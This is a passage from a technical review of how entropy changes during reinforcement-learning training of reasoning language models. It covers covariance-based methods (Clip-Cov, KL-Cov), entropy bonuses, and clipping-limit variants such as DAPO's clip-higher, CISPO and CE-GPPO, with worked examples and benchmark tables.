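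$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives how changing a token's score affects the entropy H. The derivative of H with respect to the score of token v is −π(v)(log π(v) + H), where π(v) is the token's probability. Because the average log-probability is −H, raising a token's score lowers entropy if its log-probability is above average and raises entropy if it is below.

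Under the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, the change in a token's score, Δz, is the step size s times the token's advantage. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy H is 0.80. Giving the first token an advantage of 1 and the others 0 changes entropy by −0.7 × (−0.36 + 0.80) × s, a fall of about 0.31s. Giving only the third token an advantage of 1 changes it by −0.1 × (−2.30 + 0.80) × s, a rise of about 0.15s. With s = 0.1, rewarding the first token raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.72 and lowers entropy from 0.80 to 0.77.

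A penalty changes entropy in the opposite direction from a reward. Penalising the likely token raises entropy by 0.31s, and penalising the unlikely one lowers it by 0.15s. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards likely tokens or penalises unlikely ones.

Trainers of language models rarely use the natural gradient because it takes too much computation. In the ordinary policy gradient, a token's score changes in proportion to its advantage times its probability, so the scores of rare tokens change less. With learning rate η and advantages measured from the average reward, rewarding the likely token in the example lowers entropy by 0.099η, and rewarding the unlikely one raises it by 0.032η. The ratio is about three to one, compared with about two to one under the natural gradient.

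A model that is usually right when it is confident will thus lose entropy under ordinary training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this covariance between confidence and correctness in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B and treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance was large early in training, shrank later and never became negative, and it closely tracked how fast entropy fell. It was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. Pass@k training takes its smallest steps on easy prompts, which gives it another way to preserve entropy.

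The formula assumes that every score has its own parameter, whereas a real model's scores share parameters. Even so, when Yu, Li and Wu (2026) applied it to neighbouring checkpoints of their training runs in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, it correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 95.5% of cases, excluding a run that had broken down.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a term for methods whose positive and negative advantages do not balance:

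$$\Delta H \approx \eta\,\big[(m_S-m_F)\,H - \mathrm{Cov}(A,\log\pi)\big]$$

Here m_S and m_F are the average positive and negative weights. They are equal in GRPO, so the new term vanishes. PKPO's weights are never negative, so the formula predicts that PKPO loses entropy more slowly. Walder and Karkhanis saw this, but Jiang and colleagues saw the opposite. The term is doubtful in any case, because adding the same constant to every advantage changes m_S − m_F. Like any baseline, that constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it cannot change the expected entropy to first order.

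### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and code. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. One formula fitted all the runs:

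$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

In the formula R = b − ae^H, R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the model's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. The remaining gain at entropy H is a(e^H − 1), which is 1.72a at H = 1 and 0.11a at H = 0.1. By this formula, a model whose entropy has fallen from 1 to 0.1 has already made 94% of the gain that was possible at H = 1.

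Cui and colleagues also used the relation to predict accuracy, fitting a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicting the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. Three training algorithms gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a and b changed smoothly with model size, so small models might be used to predict where a larger model's accuracy will level off.

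These predictions are a harder test than the fit itself, because a curve with two free constants can easily match data in which entropy and accuracy both move steadily in one direction. But they don't show that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Cui and colleagues caution that other training set-ups show different patterns. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting value throughout training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The ceiling applies to single-answer accuracy in training without entropy control, and it doesn't show how pass@k changes at large k.

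### Restraining the few tokens with the highest covariance

Cui and colleagues found that a small number of tokens accounted for much of the covariance. They computed each sampled token's contribution as

$$c_i = \big(\log\pi(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big)$$

with both averages taken over all tokens in the batch. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution was 0.003, while the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1 and the top 0.02% averaged 5.7. Their two methods restrain only tokens from this extreme group.

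Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens whose contribution lies between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. It selects 0.02% of the batch, or about 400 tokens in a batch of two million. KL-Cov selects the top 0.2% of tokens by contribution for the 7B model and the top 0.02% for the 32B model. It keeps these tokens in the update but adds a penalty to the loss for moving their probabilities away from their values at sampling. The published code measures that movement as the absolute change in log-probability.

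Most of the extreme tokens are probably unlikely tokens in wrong answers, although Cui and colleagues describe the danger mainly as rewards for tokens that were already likely. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, and its average over sampled tokens is about −H. If H is 0.5, roughly the level that Yue and colleagues measured for a base model, the first factor (the log-probability minus its average) is at most 0.5. The largest advantage GRPO can give with eight rollouts is 2.65, so a rewarded token can contribute at most about 1.3. A token with probability 0.002 in the only wrong answer of eight contributes about 15. Yu and colleagues also found that a few extreme tokens accounted for a larger share of the high positive contributions in failed answers than in successful ones. Much of the effect of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may therefore come from softening penalties on rare tokens.

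Cui and colleagues trained on competition mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt and eight updates per batch, then tested on seven benchmarks:

| | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: mean of seven | 32B: AIME 2024 | 32B: AIME 2025 | 32B: mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 39.1 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.2 |
| GRPO, higher upper clipping limit | 18.1 | 11.5 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 46.5 |
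| Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 41.1 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 |

The means here are plain averages of the seven scores. They differ by up to 1.3 points from the paper's averages, which put KL-Cov slightly ahead of Clip-Cov at 7B. By either average, both methods gained two or three points over GRPO with the smaller model and five or six with the larger one. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off near zero, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. All these scores measure single-answer accuracy, so they do not show that the models could solve a wider range of problems.

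Yu and colleagues later compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, with 8,000 problems and one run each. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3B and KL-Cov had the highest at 7B, which supports both methods. But the 7B run with Clip-Cov collapsed between steps 3,600 and 4,000, when its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that put a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once almost every rollout failed, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens in Clip-Cov's range, so the method could do little to help the model recover.

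*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent trained on one or a few GPUs. Entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the next two. The fourth raised the upper clipping limit, but this was not enough. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Paying the model for entropy

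The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy H, weighted by a coefficient α, to the usual objective. Cui and colleagues found that the bonus had little effect on entropy when α was 0.0001 or 0.001. Entropy held steady at 0.005, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also steadied entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

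A model with one token to choose shows why the range of useful values is so narrow. Suppose its vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and one of them earns a reward of 1. The policy that maximises expected reward plus αH gives each token a probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the token's reward. With α = 0.05, the correct token gets 99.97% of the probability. With α = 0.1 it gets 13%, and with α = 0.2 only 0.1%. Each wrong token is still very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they take over. (These values of α are not comparable with those in the experiments, where the bonus applies at every position of a long answer.)

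As on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the entropy bonus spreads probability over bad tokens as well as good ones. If this makes every rollout fail, the reward-based advantages all become zero, and the remaining bonus raises entropy further.

#### An adjustable bonus

He and colleagues, whose scheme Jin and colleagues tested, avoid a fixed α by setting a target entropy δ. The bonus is active only when entropy is below δ. Its strength c changes after every step:

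$$\alpha_k = c_k\,\mathbf{1}[H_k<\delta], \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k+\beta & \text{if } H_k<\delta\\ c_k-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This method raises or lowers c gradually, so it responds late. If c starts at zero and β is 0.0001, c takes 50 steps to reach 0.005, and much of the entropy loss can happen in that time. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues described above, δ was the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before training. Entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around this target.

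With the adjustable bonus, the trainer no longer has to guess α but still has to choose δ, and there is no theory for choosing it. The starting model's entropy is a convenient choice, but it includes the uncertainty behind that model's mistakes, which training is supposed to remove.

### An entropy term inside the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, use entropy to decide which tokens to learn from most. In Qwen2.5's answers, they found higher entropy at words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. Sentences unlike anything the base model usually wrote also had higher entropy. The method adds a term to each token's advantage:

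$$A'_t = A_t + \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The training code treats the entropy H as a fixed number, so the method creates no direct incentive to raise it. With GRPO, the method uses α = 0.4 and κ = 2. In the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360, a token at a position with an entropy of 1 has its advantage raised from 1.73 to 2.13 if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the cap applies and the advantage goes from −0.58 to −0.29. At an entropy of 0.05, the added term is only 0.02. The method therefore strengthens rewards and weakens penalties mainly where entropy is high, and the cap prevents a penalty from becoming a reward.

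The entropy term does not generally keep entropy high, because a larger reward for a token makes the model more certain of that token, which shrinks the term in later updates. With the term, entropy settled at 0.17 during training, slightly below the GRPO baseline, which used a raised upper clipping limit. Without the raised limit, GRPO's entropy fell to 0.03. An ordinary entropy bonus made entropy spike sharply.

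The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.2 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 54.4 | 88.8 |
| GRPO | 10.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 9.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 57.4 | 70.4 |
| GRPO with entropy in the advantage | 11.8 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 74.0 |

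The method recovered part of what GRPO had lost on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, but the base model stayed well ahead on both at large k. On AIME 2025 the trained model overtook the base model, a result Cheng and colleagues emphasise, but only by one problem out of 30. The method worked better with PPO, raising pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 43.3% to 56.7%. With Llama-3.2-3B and GRPO, pass@128 on AMC 2023 fell from 69.9% to 65.1%. The method helps enough models to be worth using, but it doesn't reliably restore the range of problems the base model could solve.

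The method also needs careful tuning. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 under PPO lowered the average score from 51.9 to 47.1, and removing the cap under GRPO lowered it from 52.0 to 48.5. The trained models also wrote longer answers, so each of the k samples takes more compute.

### Where the removed probability goes

Penalising a wrong answer frees probability for other answers. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that most of it goes to the answer the model already prefers rather than to good alternatives, which they call the squeezing effect.

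In the three-token example, suppose the model samples the token with probability 0.1 and the verifier rejects the answer. An ordinary gradient step of size 0.5 lowers that token's score by 0.45. It also raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.35 for the likely token and 0.10 for the middle one. The probabilities change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The likely token gains more than the rejected token loses because it also takes probability from the middle token, which the model did not sample.

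SPS (Steering Probability Squeezing) alternates between two stages of training. The first is ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The second keeps three of the eight, favoring those to which the model assigns low probability, and trains the model to imitate them. Huo and colleagues call the second stage inverse reinforcement learning, a term for learning from demonstrations, but here the demonstrations are the model's own answers.

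On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method reached a pass@128 of 63.3% on BRUMO, a set of competition problems, ten points higher than GRPO. This is the paper's most prominent result, but BRUMO is small, so the gain needs confirmation on other benchmarks. The method is also risky because the improbable rollouts it prefers include wrong answers, so the second stage restores some of the probability that the first stage rightly removed. If the argument above about rare penalised tokens is right, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov address a related problem with less computation by limiting those updates in the first place.

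Jin and colleagues attribute more of the entropy loss to rewards. They conclude from theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse, and they propose adjusting the weight of those tokens in the loss. The covariance formula allows for both causes. Their relative importance probably depends on how often the model is right and how peaked its probabilities already are.

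### Updates per batch and the choice of problems

Some settings that trainers choose for other reasons also change how fast entropy falls. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch of rollouts. With the usual clipping limits, more updates per batch made entropy fall faster and raised the reward on training problems. Average accuracy on held-out mathematics improved by less than a point, while pass@64 fell on mathematics and other tasks. A trainer who cares about pass@k should therefore try fewer updates per batch before adding a new term to the loss, although this means generating more rollouts for the same number of updates.

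They also trained on subsets of about 17,000 problems. Smaller subsets left the model with lower entropy, as did subsets chosen to contain similar problems, at every size but one. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems was about as accurate as one trained on all 17,000, a first sign that lower entropy doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

### Overall entropy as a target

Jin and colleagues compared entropy with benchmark scores over the course of training on mathematics. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the score was always higher when entropy was higher, and −1 the reverse:

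| | Average accuracy of one answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, higher entropy tended to accompany higher pass@64, but the correlation was never strong. Entropy was only weakly related to single-answer accuracy, except on AIME 2024. On programming, which the model did not train on, accuracy was highest when entropy was lowest, so no single entropy level could be best for all of these measures.

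Yu and colleagues compared six objectives and also found that low entropy did not always come with low accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training and still reached 71.0% on MATH-500 with the 7B model. At 3B, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy. Among the 7B models, DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and other changes, had the best single-answer accuracy on MATH-500, but two other objectives had higher pass@64. Each objective had one training run at each size, so small differences in rank mean little, but GTPO's 71% accuracy with entropy close to zero is unlikely to be noise.

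Even the paper that introduced Clip-Cov and KL-Cov found no relation between the entropy level it set and performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which performance improved even though entropy was deliberately minimised.

An average over tokens hides what kind of uncertainty the model has lost. For one prompt with success probability p, Yu and colleagues split it by outcome:

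$$H = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose the entropy is 0.3 in correct answers and 0.6 in wrong ones. If the fraction of correct answers, p, rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the entropy within each group stays the same, overall entropy falls from 0.48 to 0.36. This drop can look like the start of a collapse, even though only the model's accuracy has changed.

In all 12 final models that Yu and colleagues examined, wrong answers had higher entropy than correct ones. Part of that difference could arise because wrong answers come more often from hard prompts, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts with at least eight correct and eight wrong samples. The difference remained clear in 10 of the 12 models. A method that raises overall entropy may therefore mostly preserve the uncertainty that leads to mistakes.

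*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) tested the two sources of entropy separately by changing the advantages of only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. Changing them for correct answers kept entropy above the baseline throughout training, and the extra entropy was useful for reasoning. Changing them for wrong answers lowered entropy without harming reasoning. The paper's explanation is that wrong answers often share long opening passages with correct ones, so uniform penalties also make correct answers less likely. Both results support looking at where entropy changes before trying to restore it.

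### What to watch instead

Measuring entropy separately for correct and wrong answers is the easiest improvement, because the trainer already has the verifier's grades and the model's token probabilities. The comparison should use the same prompts at each checkpoint and enough samples to include both kinds of answer. A fall in entropy among wrong answers is usually harmless, but a fall among correct ones needs checking, because the model may have lost a method or may now be wording the same method more consistently.

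Yu and colleagues told these apart by grouping correct, soundly reasoned answers by their main strategy and computing an effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the groups' shares. This number is 4 for four equally common strategies, but only 1.4 for two strategies with shares of 90% and 10%, because the second is rare. Every trained model for which they could report this number had lost some variety. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@k at large k, but Yu and colleagues call this finding exploratory. A second model has to judge and group the answers, and people have to check its work, so the measure suits occasional checkpoints better than every step.

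Jin and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct answers higher average token probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both but narrowed the gap, and a negative entropy bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, narrowed it further. A narrower gap makes the model's own confidence less useful for choosing among k answers. A small positive bonus reduced the narrowing, a benefit of entropy control that pass@1 and pass@k don't measure.

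For sudden breakdowns like that of Clip-Cov at 7B, the useful signals are answer length, the share of answers in the required format, and the share of prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward. Verma likewise advises checking entropy alongside the spread of rewards and answer length when entropy collapses and then explodes.

Overall entropy remains useful before reinforcement learning begins, because supervised fine-tuning, in which most models first learn to imitate written solutions, can also collapse it. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two code models for between one and about six epochs, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the best pass@10 reached during GRPO, averaged over three runs, fell from 80.6% to 48.1% as the fine-tuning got longer. The checkpoints with higher pass@1 before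 GRPO tended to do worse after it. Aphale and Liu attribute this to the groups of answers sampled from a collapsed model, which seldom contain both right and wrong answers, so the model learns little from them. Choosing a starting checkpoint by pass@1 alone could therefore mean picking the one that learns least from GRPO.

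## Setting the clipping limits

The clipped loss already has an upper and a lower limit that affect entropy, so a trainer can try changing these before adding a new term. The limits are 1 + ε_high and 1 − ε_low, and they apply to w, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Most implementations set both ε values to 0.2.

### What the limits do to one token

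Training stops pushing up a rewarded token's probability once w rises above the upper limit, and stops pushing down a penalised token's probability once w falls below the lower limit. Both can resume in the next batch, when w starts again from 1.

Because the limits apply to a ratio, a rare token has much less room to rise in absolute probability than a common one. At ε_high = 0.2, a token sampled with probability 0.01 gets upward pushes only until it reaches 0.012. The upper limit never affects a token that starts above 1/1.2 = 0.83, because the token would need a probability above 1 to reach it. A token at 0.9, for example, would have to reach 1.08. The lower limit does affect common tokens. At ε_low = 0.2, it stops the downward push on the token at 0.9 when it reaches 0.72.

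The difference builds up over many batches. If every batch raised the rare token's probability exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with ε_high = 0.2 and 16 with ε_high = 0.28.

A token's probability can still move past these figures because clipping doesn't limit the first update on a batch. If a large step overshoots, clipping doesn't bring the probability back, so it can't guarantee stable training. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO scored 0.73 on one benchmark with four passes over each batch and 0.04 with sixteen.

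### Raising the upper limit

In March 2025, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, which proposed raising only the upper limit, a change they called "clip-higher". In their first GRPO runs, entropy had collapsed and the answers to some prompts were nearly identical. They also found that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that the limit was mainly preventing unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. They raised ε_high to 0.28 and left ε_low at 0.2, because raising ε_low too would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

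They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 16 updates per batch. Clip-higher kept entropy from collapsing, and in later runs a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance. The full method reached 50% on AIME 2024, but clip-higher accounts for little of the improvement. These are the scores as the team added one change after another, each an average over 32 answers per problem:

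| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the answer's length | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher added 2 of the 20 points, and replacing the uninformative prompts added 8. A gain of 2 points is small, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3. The order in which the changes were added matters because a change that keeps answers varied might make later ones more useful. The scores measure single-answer accuracy, and DAPO-32B was among the models that fell behind their base models at large k in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

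Jin and colleagues changed the limits one at a time on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising ε_high to 0.28 (clip-higher) stopped the collapse and made entropy rise. Loosening the lower limit by raising ε_low to 0.28 produced the worst collapse of any setting, while tightening it to 0.12 kept entropy above the default run. Removing both limits left entropy higher than in any setting except clip-higher. That run also had the second-highest average accuracy and pass@64 on mathematics, so the limits may not be needed for stability when there are few updates per batch.

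### Why the two limits have opposite effects

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern by first removing the effect of the reward. If the verifier marks answers at random, every token gets rewards and penalties equally often. These cancel on average, so entropy should not change.

Clipping upsets the balance. A token above the upper limit still gets penalties but no longer gets rewards, and a token below the lower limit still gets rewards but no longer gets penalties. If the clipped tokens are rare ones, the upper limit removes rewards that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit removes penalties that would have reduced it. Under the natural gradient, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

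$$\Delta H \approx c\,\Big[\,p_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi \mid \text{low}] - H\big) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi \mid \text{high}] - H\big)\Big]$$

Here p_low is the total probability of the tokens below the lower limit, and p_high is the total probability of the tokens above the upper limit. The averages are over those two sets of tokens. The positive constant c combines the learning rate with the size and frequency of the rewards.

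If four tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy H is 0.17. Clipping a rare token above the upper limit lowers entropy by 0.01 × (4.61 − 0.17)c = 0.044c, and clipping one below the lower limit raises it by the same amount. Clipping the common token would reverse the signs, but the upper limit can't clip a token whose probability was already above 0.83 at sampling.

The result therefore depends on each position having one dominant token. Park and colleagues prove the result for one small update, made from one sample of the dominant token, in a simplified model where every context has its own adjustable scores. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their condition requires the dominant token to have a probability of about 0.987. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of 0.99 or above before training, and 86% did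 after 360 steps. The proof covers most positions, but leaves out the uncertain ones where the model chooses between approaches. They also tested the condition by training a randomly initialised model, whose probabilities are close to uniform, and found that its entropy stayed roughly constant.

#### Tests on real models

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards, and entropy moved as predicted when they changed either limit. With both ε values at 0.2, entropy fell, so the upper limit had the larger effect. Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models. Other researchers had found that random rewards improve Qwen's benchmark scores, and Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy may be the reason.

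A more direct test used real rewards and AdamW, the optimizer that most trainers use. Park and colleagues made one update to Qwen2.5-3B, made four copies of the model and the optimizer's state, and then made the second update with neither limit, only the lower, only the upper, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. All four copies had the same history and data, so the limits must have caused the differences.

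Real rewards also lower entropy. When a model was trained on mathematics with no upper limit and the usual lower limit, its entropy still fell, although the same settings had raised entropy under random rewards. Raising the upper limit can slow this fall but may not stop it.

The largest experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times per setting. The ranges are standard deviations across the three runs, in percentage points:

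| | Pass@32, mean of four benchmarks | Single-answer accuracy, mean of four | AIME 2024, pass@32 | MATH-500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ε values at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 26.3 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 24.9 ± 7.0 | 80.0 ± 14.4 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | 85.7 ± 11.3 |

Removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 by five points and left average accuracy unchanged. But MATH-500 scores then varied by 11 points across the three runs, compared with about one point with both limits, so at least one run must have gone badly. Removing the lower limit caused a similar spread and had no benefit. A moderately raised upper limit looks safer than none.

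They also trained the 3B model with 15 combinations of clipping limits, with ε_high from 0.2 to 0.3 and ε_low from 0.1 to 0.3. Combinations with higher entropy had higher pass@32 on GSM8K, while single-answer accuracy showed no clear trend. They advise using both limits to control entropy, whereas most earlier work tuned only the upper one.

### Keeping a gradient for clipped tokens

Raising a limit delays the point at which a token drops out of the update. Two other methods keep it in.

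*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a large open-weight reasoning model, reports that GRPO was failing to teach the base model long chains of reasoning because of clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, were rare in the base model's answers. After the first update on a batch, their ratios tended to exceed the upper limit, so they contributed nothing to the other 15 updates. With so many updates per batch, clip-higher helped less than the team had hoped.

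Their replacement, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), goes back to the ordinary policy gradient and uses the ratio as a weight on it. The weight has a cap:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(w,\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]$$

CISPO limits how strongly one update pushes a token's probability, but not how far that probability can move over the batch. The cap biases the gradient slightly, but it keeps a few tokens with huge ratios from dominating the update. The general form also allows a lower limit on the weight, which the MiniMax team chose not to use. On Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO's training problems, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half as many steps.

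*CE-GPPO* keeps PPO's rule inside the limits and gives clipped tokens a fixed weight. A rewarded token above the upper limit gets a weight of β₂(1 + ε), and a penalised token below the lower limit gets β₁(1 − ε). Setting both β values to zero gives ordinary PPO. The settings that worked best were β₂ = 1 with β₁ = 0.5 or 0.75.

The table shows the weight that each method puts on a token's gradient before multiplying by the advantage. The CISPO cap of 1.28 is only for illustration.

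| | Rewarded token, w = 1.25 | Rewarded token, w = 1.5 | Penalised token, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip-higher, 0.2 and 0.28 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| CISPO, cap of 1.28, no lower limit | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| CISPO, ε = 0.2 on both sides | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The CE-GPPO experiments trained two distilled reasoning models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. These are single-answer accuracies:

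| | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AIME 2025 | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.2 | 24.1 | 54.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 33.4 | 28.1 | 55.3 | 40.3 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 40.0 | 28.4 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5 | 42.0 | 33.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.75 | 43.6 | 31.0 | 66.0 | 51.4 |

This is also a cleaner test of clip-higher than DAPO's own table, because only the upper limit changed between the second and third rows. Raising it added between 0.3 and 8.4 points. Entropy fell to about 0.06 under plain GRPO, rose early and stayed high under clip-higher, and declined slowly under CE-GPPO.

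When all clipped penalties were dropped for the 7B model (β₁ = 0), entropy rose early in training without a clear gain in accuracy. In another run, switching β₁ from 0 to 0.5 at step 585 lowered entropy again and improved the results, which suggests allowing more exploration early in training than late.

#### Whether CISPO is stable

In the same experiments, CISPO raised the 1.5B model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 45.2 to only 47.6, while CE-GPPO raised it to 54.9. CISPO's entropy and accuracy also dropped sharply late in training. *CE-GPPO* attributes this to CISPO keeping every token's gradient without PPO's conservative updates.

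Another possible explanation is that this version of CISPO had a lower limit of 0.8 on the weight, which the MiniMax team had left out. With that limit, a penalised token that has lost nine-tenths of its probability gets eight times the weight it would get without it, as the last column of the weight table shows. Penalising rare tokens is one of the two ways to lower entropy. CE-GPPO applies the same weight of 0.8 when β₁ = 1, and in the run that combined this with β₂ = 0.5, entropy also fell fast and accuracy fell soon after.

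Other evidence on CISPO is mixed. A 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues, cited in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), found that CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms for language models. But *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving some tokens unclipped can make training unstable. How well CISPO works probably depends more on the rest of the training setup than its first results suggested.

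### What developers reported in 2026

MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models, which it trained to work as agents over up to 192,000 tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the range of the weight as 0 to 1 + ε_high. The cap prevents very large updates, and the floor of zero lets the weight shrink for tokens that the model has become unlikely to produce.

GLM-5, another open-weight model, was trained asynchronously. The model kept updating while other machines were still generating rollouts, so a rollout could come from an older version. *GLM-5* (2026) describes computing the ratio w from the token probabilities recorded during generation, which saves a separate calculation with the old model. The loss then drops tokens whose ratio falls above or below a set interval.

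Unlike PPO's clipping, this two-sided masking ignores the sign of the advantage. It removes rewards and penalties alike, so by Park and colleagues' argument it shouldn't push entropy either way under random rewards. The same is true of CISPO's cap. Moving a limit may therefore change entropy less predictably with these methods than with PPO or GRPO.

*COPC* (October 2026), a study of asynchronous training, still uses DAPO's interval of 0.80 to 1.28. But limits don't transfer between methods that define the ratio differently. GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole answer, used ε values of 0.0003 and 0.0004 in the CE-GPPO comparison and clipped nearly 15% of tokens. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tested thresholds of 2 and 8 on several versions of the ratio and found that the value needed for stability depended strongly on how outdated the rollouts were.

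A fixed upper limit may be too crude. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the upper limit for each rollout according to that rollout's advantage and keeps the lower limit fixed.

### Choosing which limit to move

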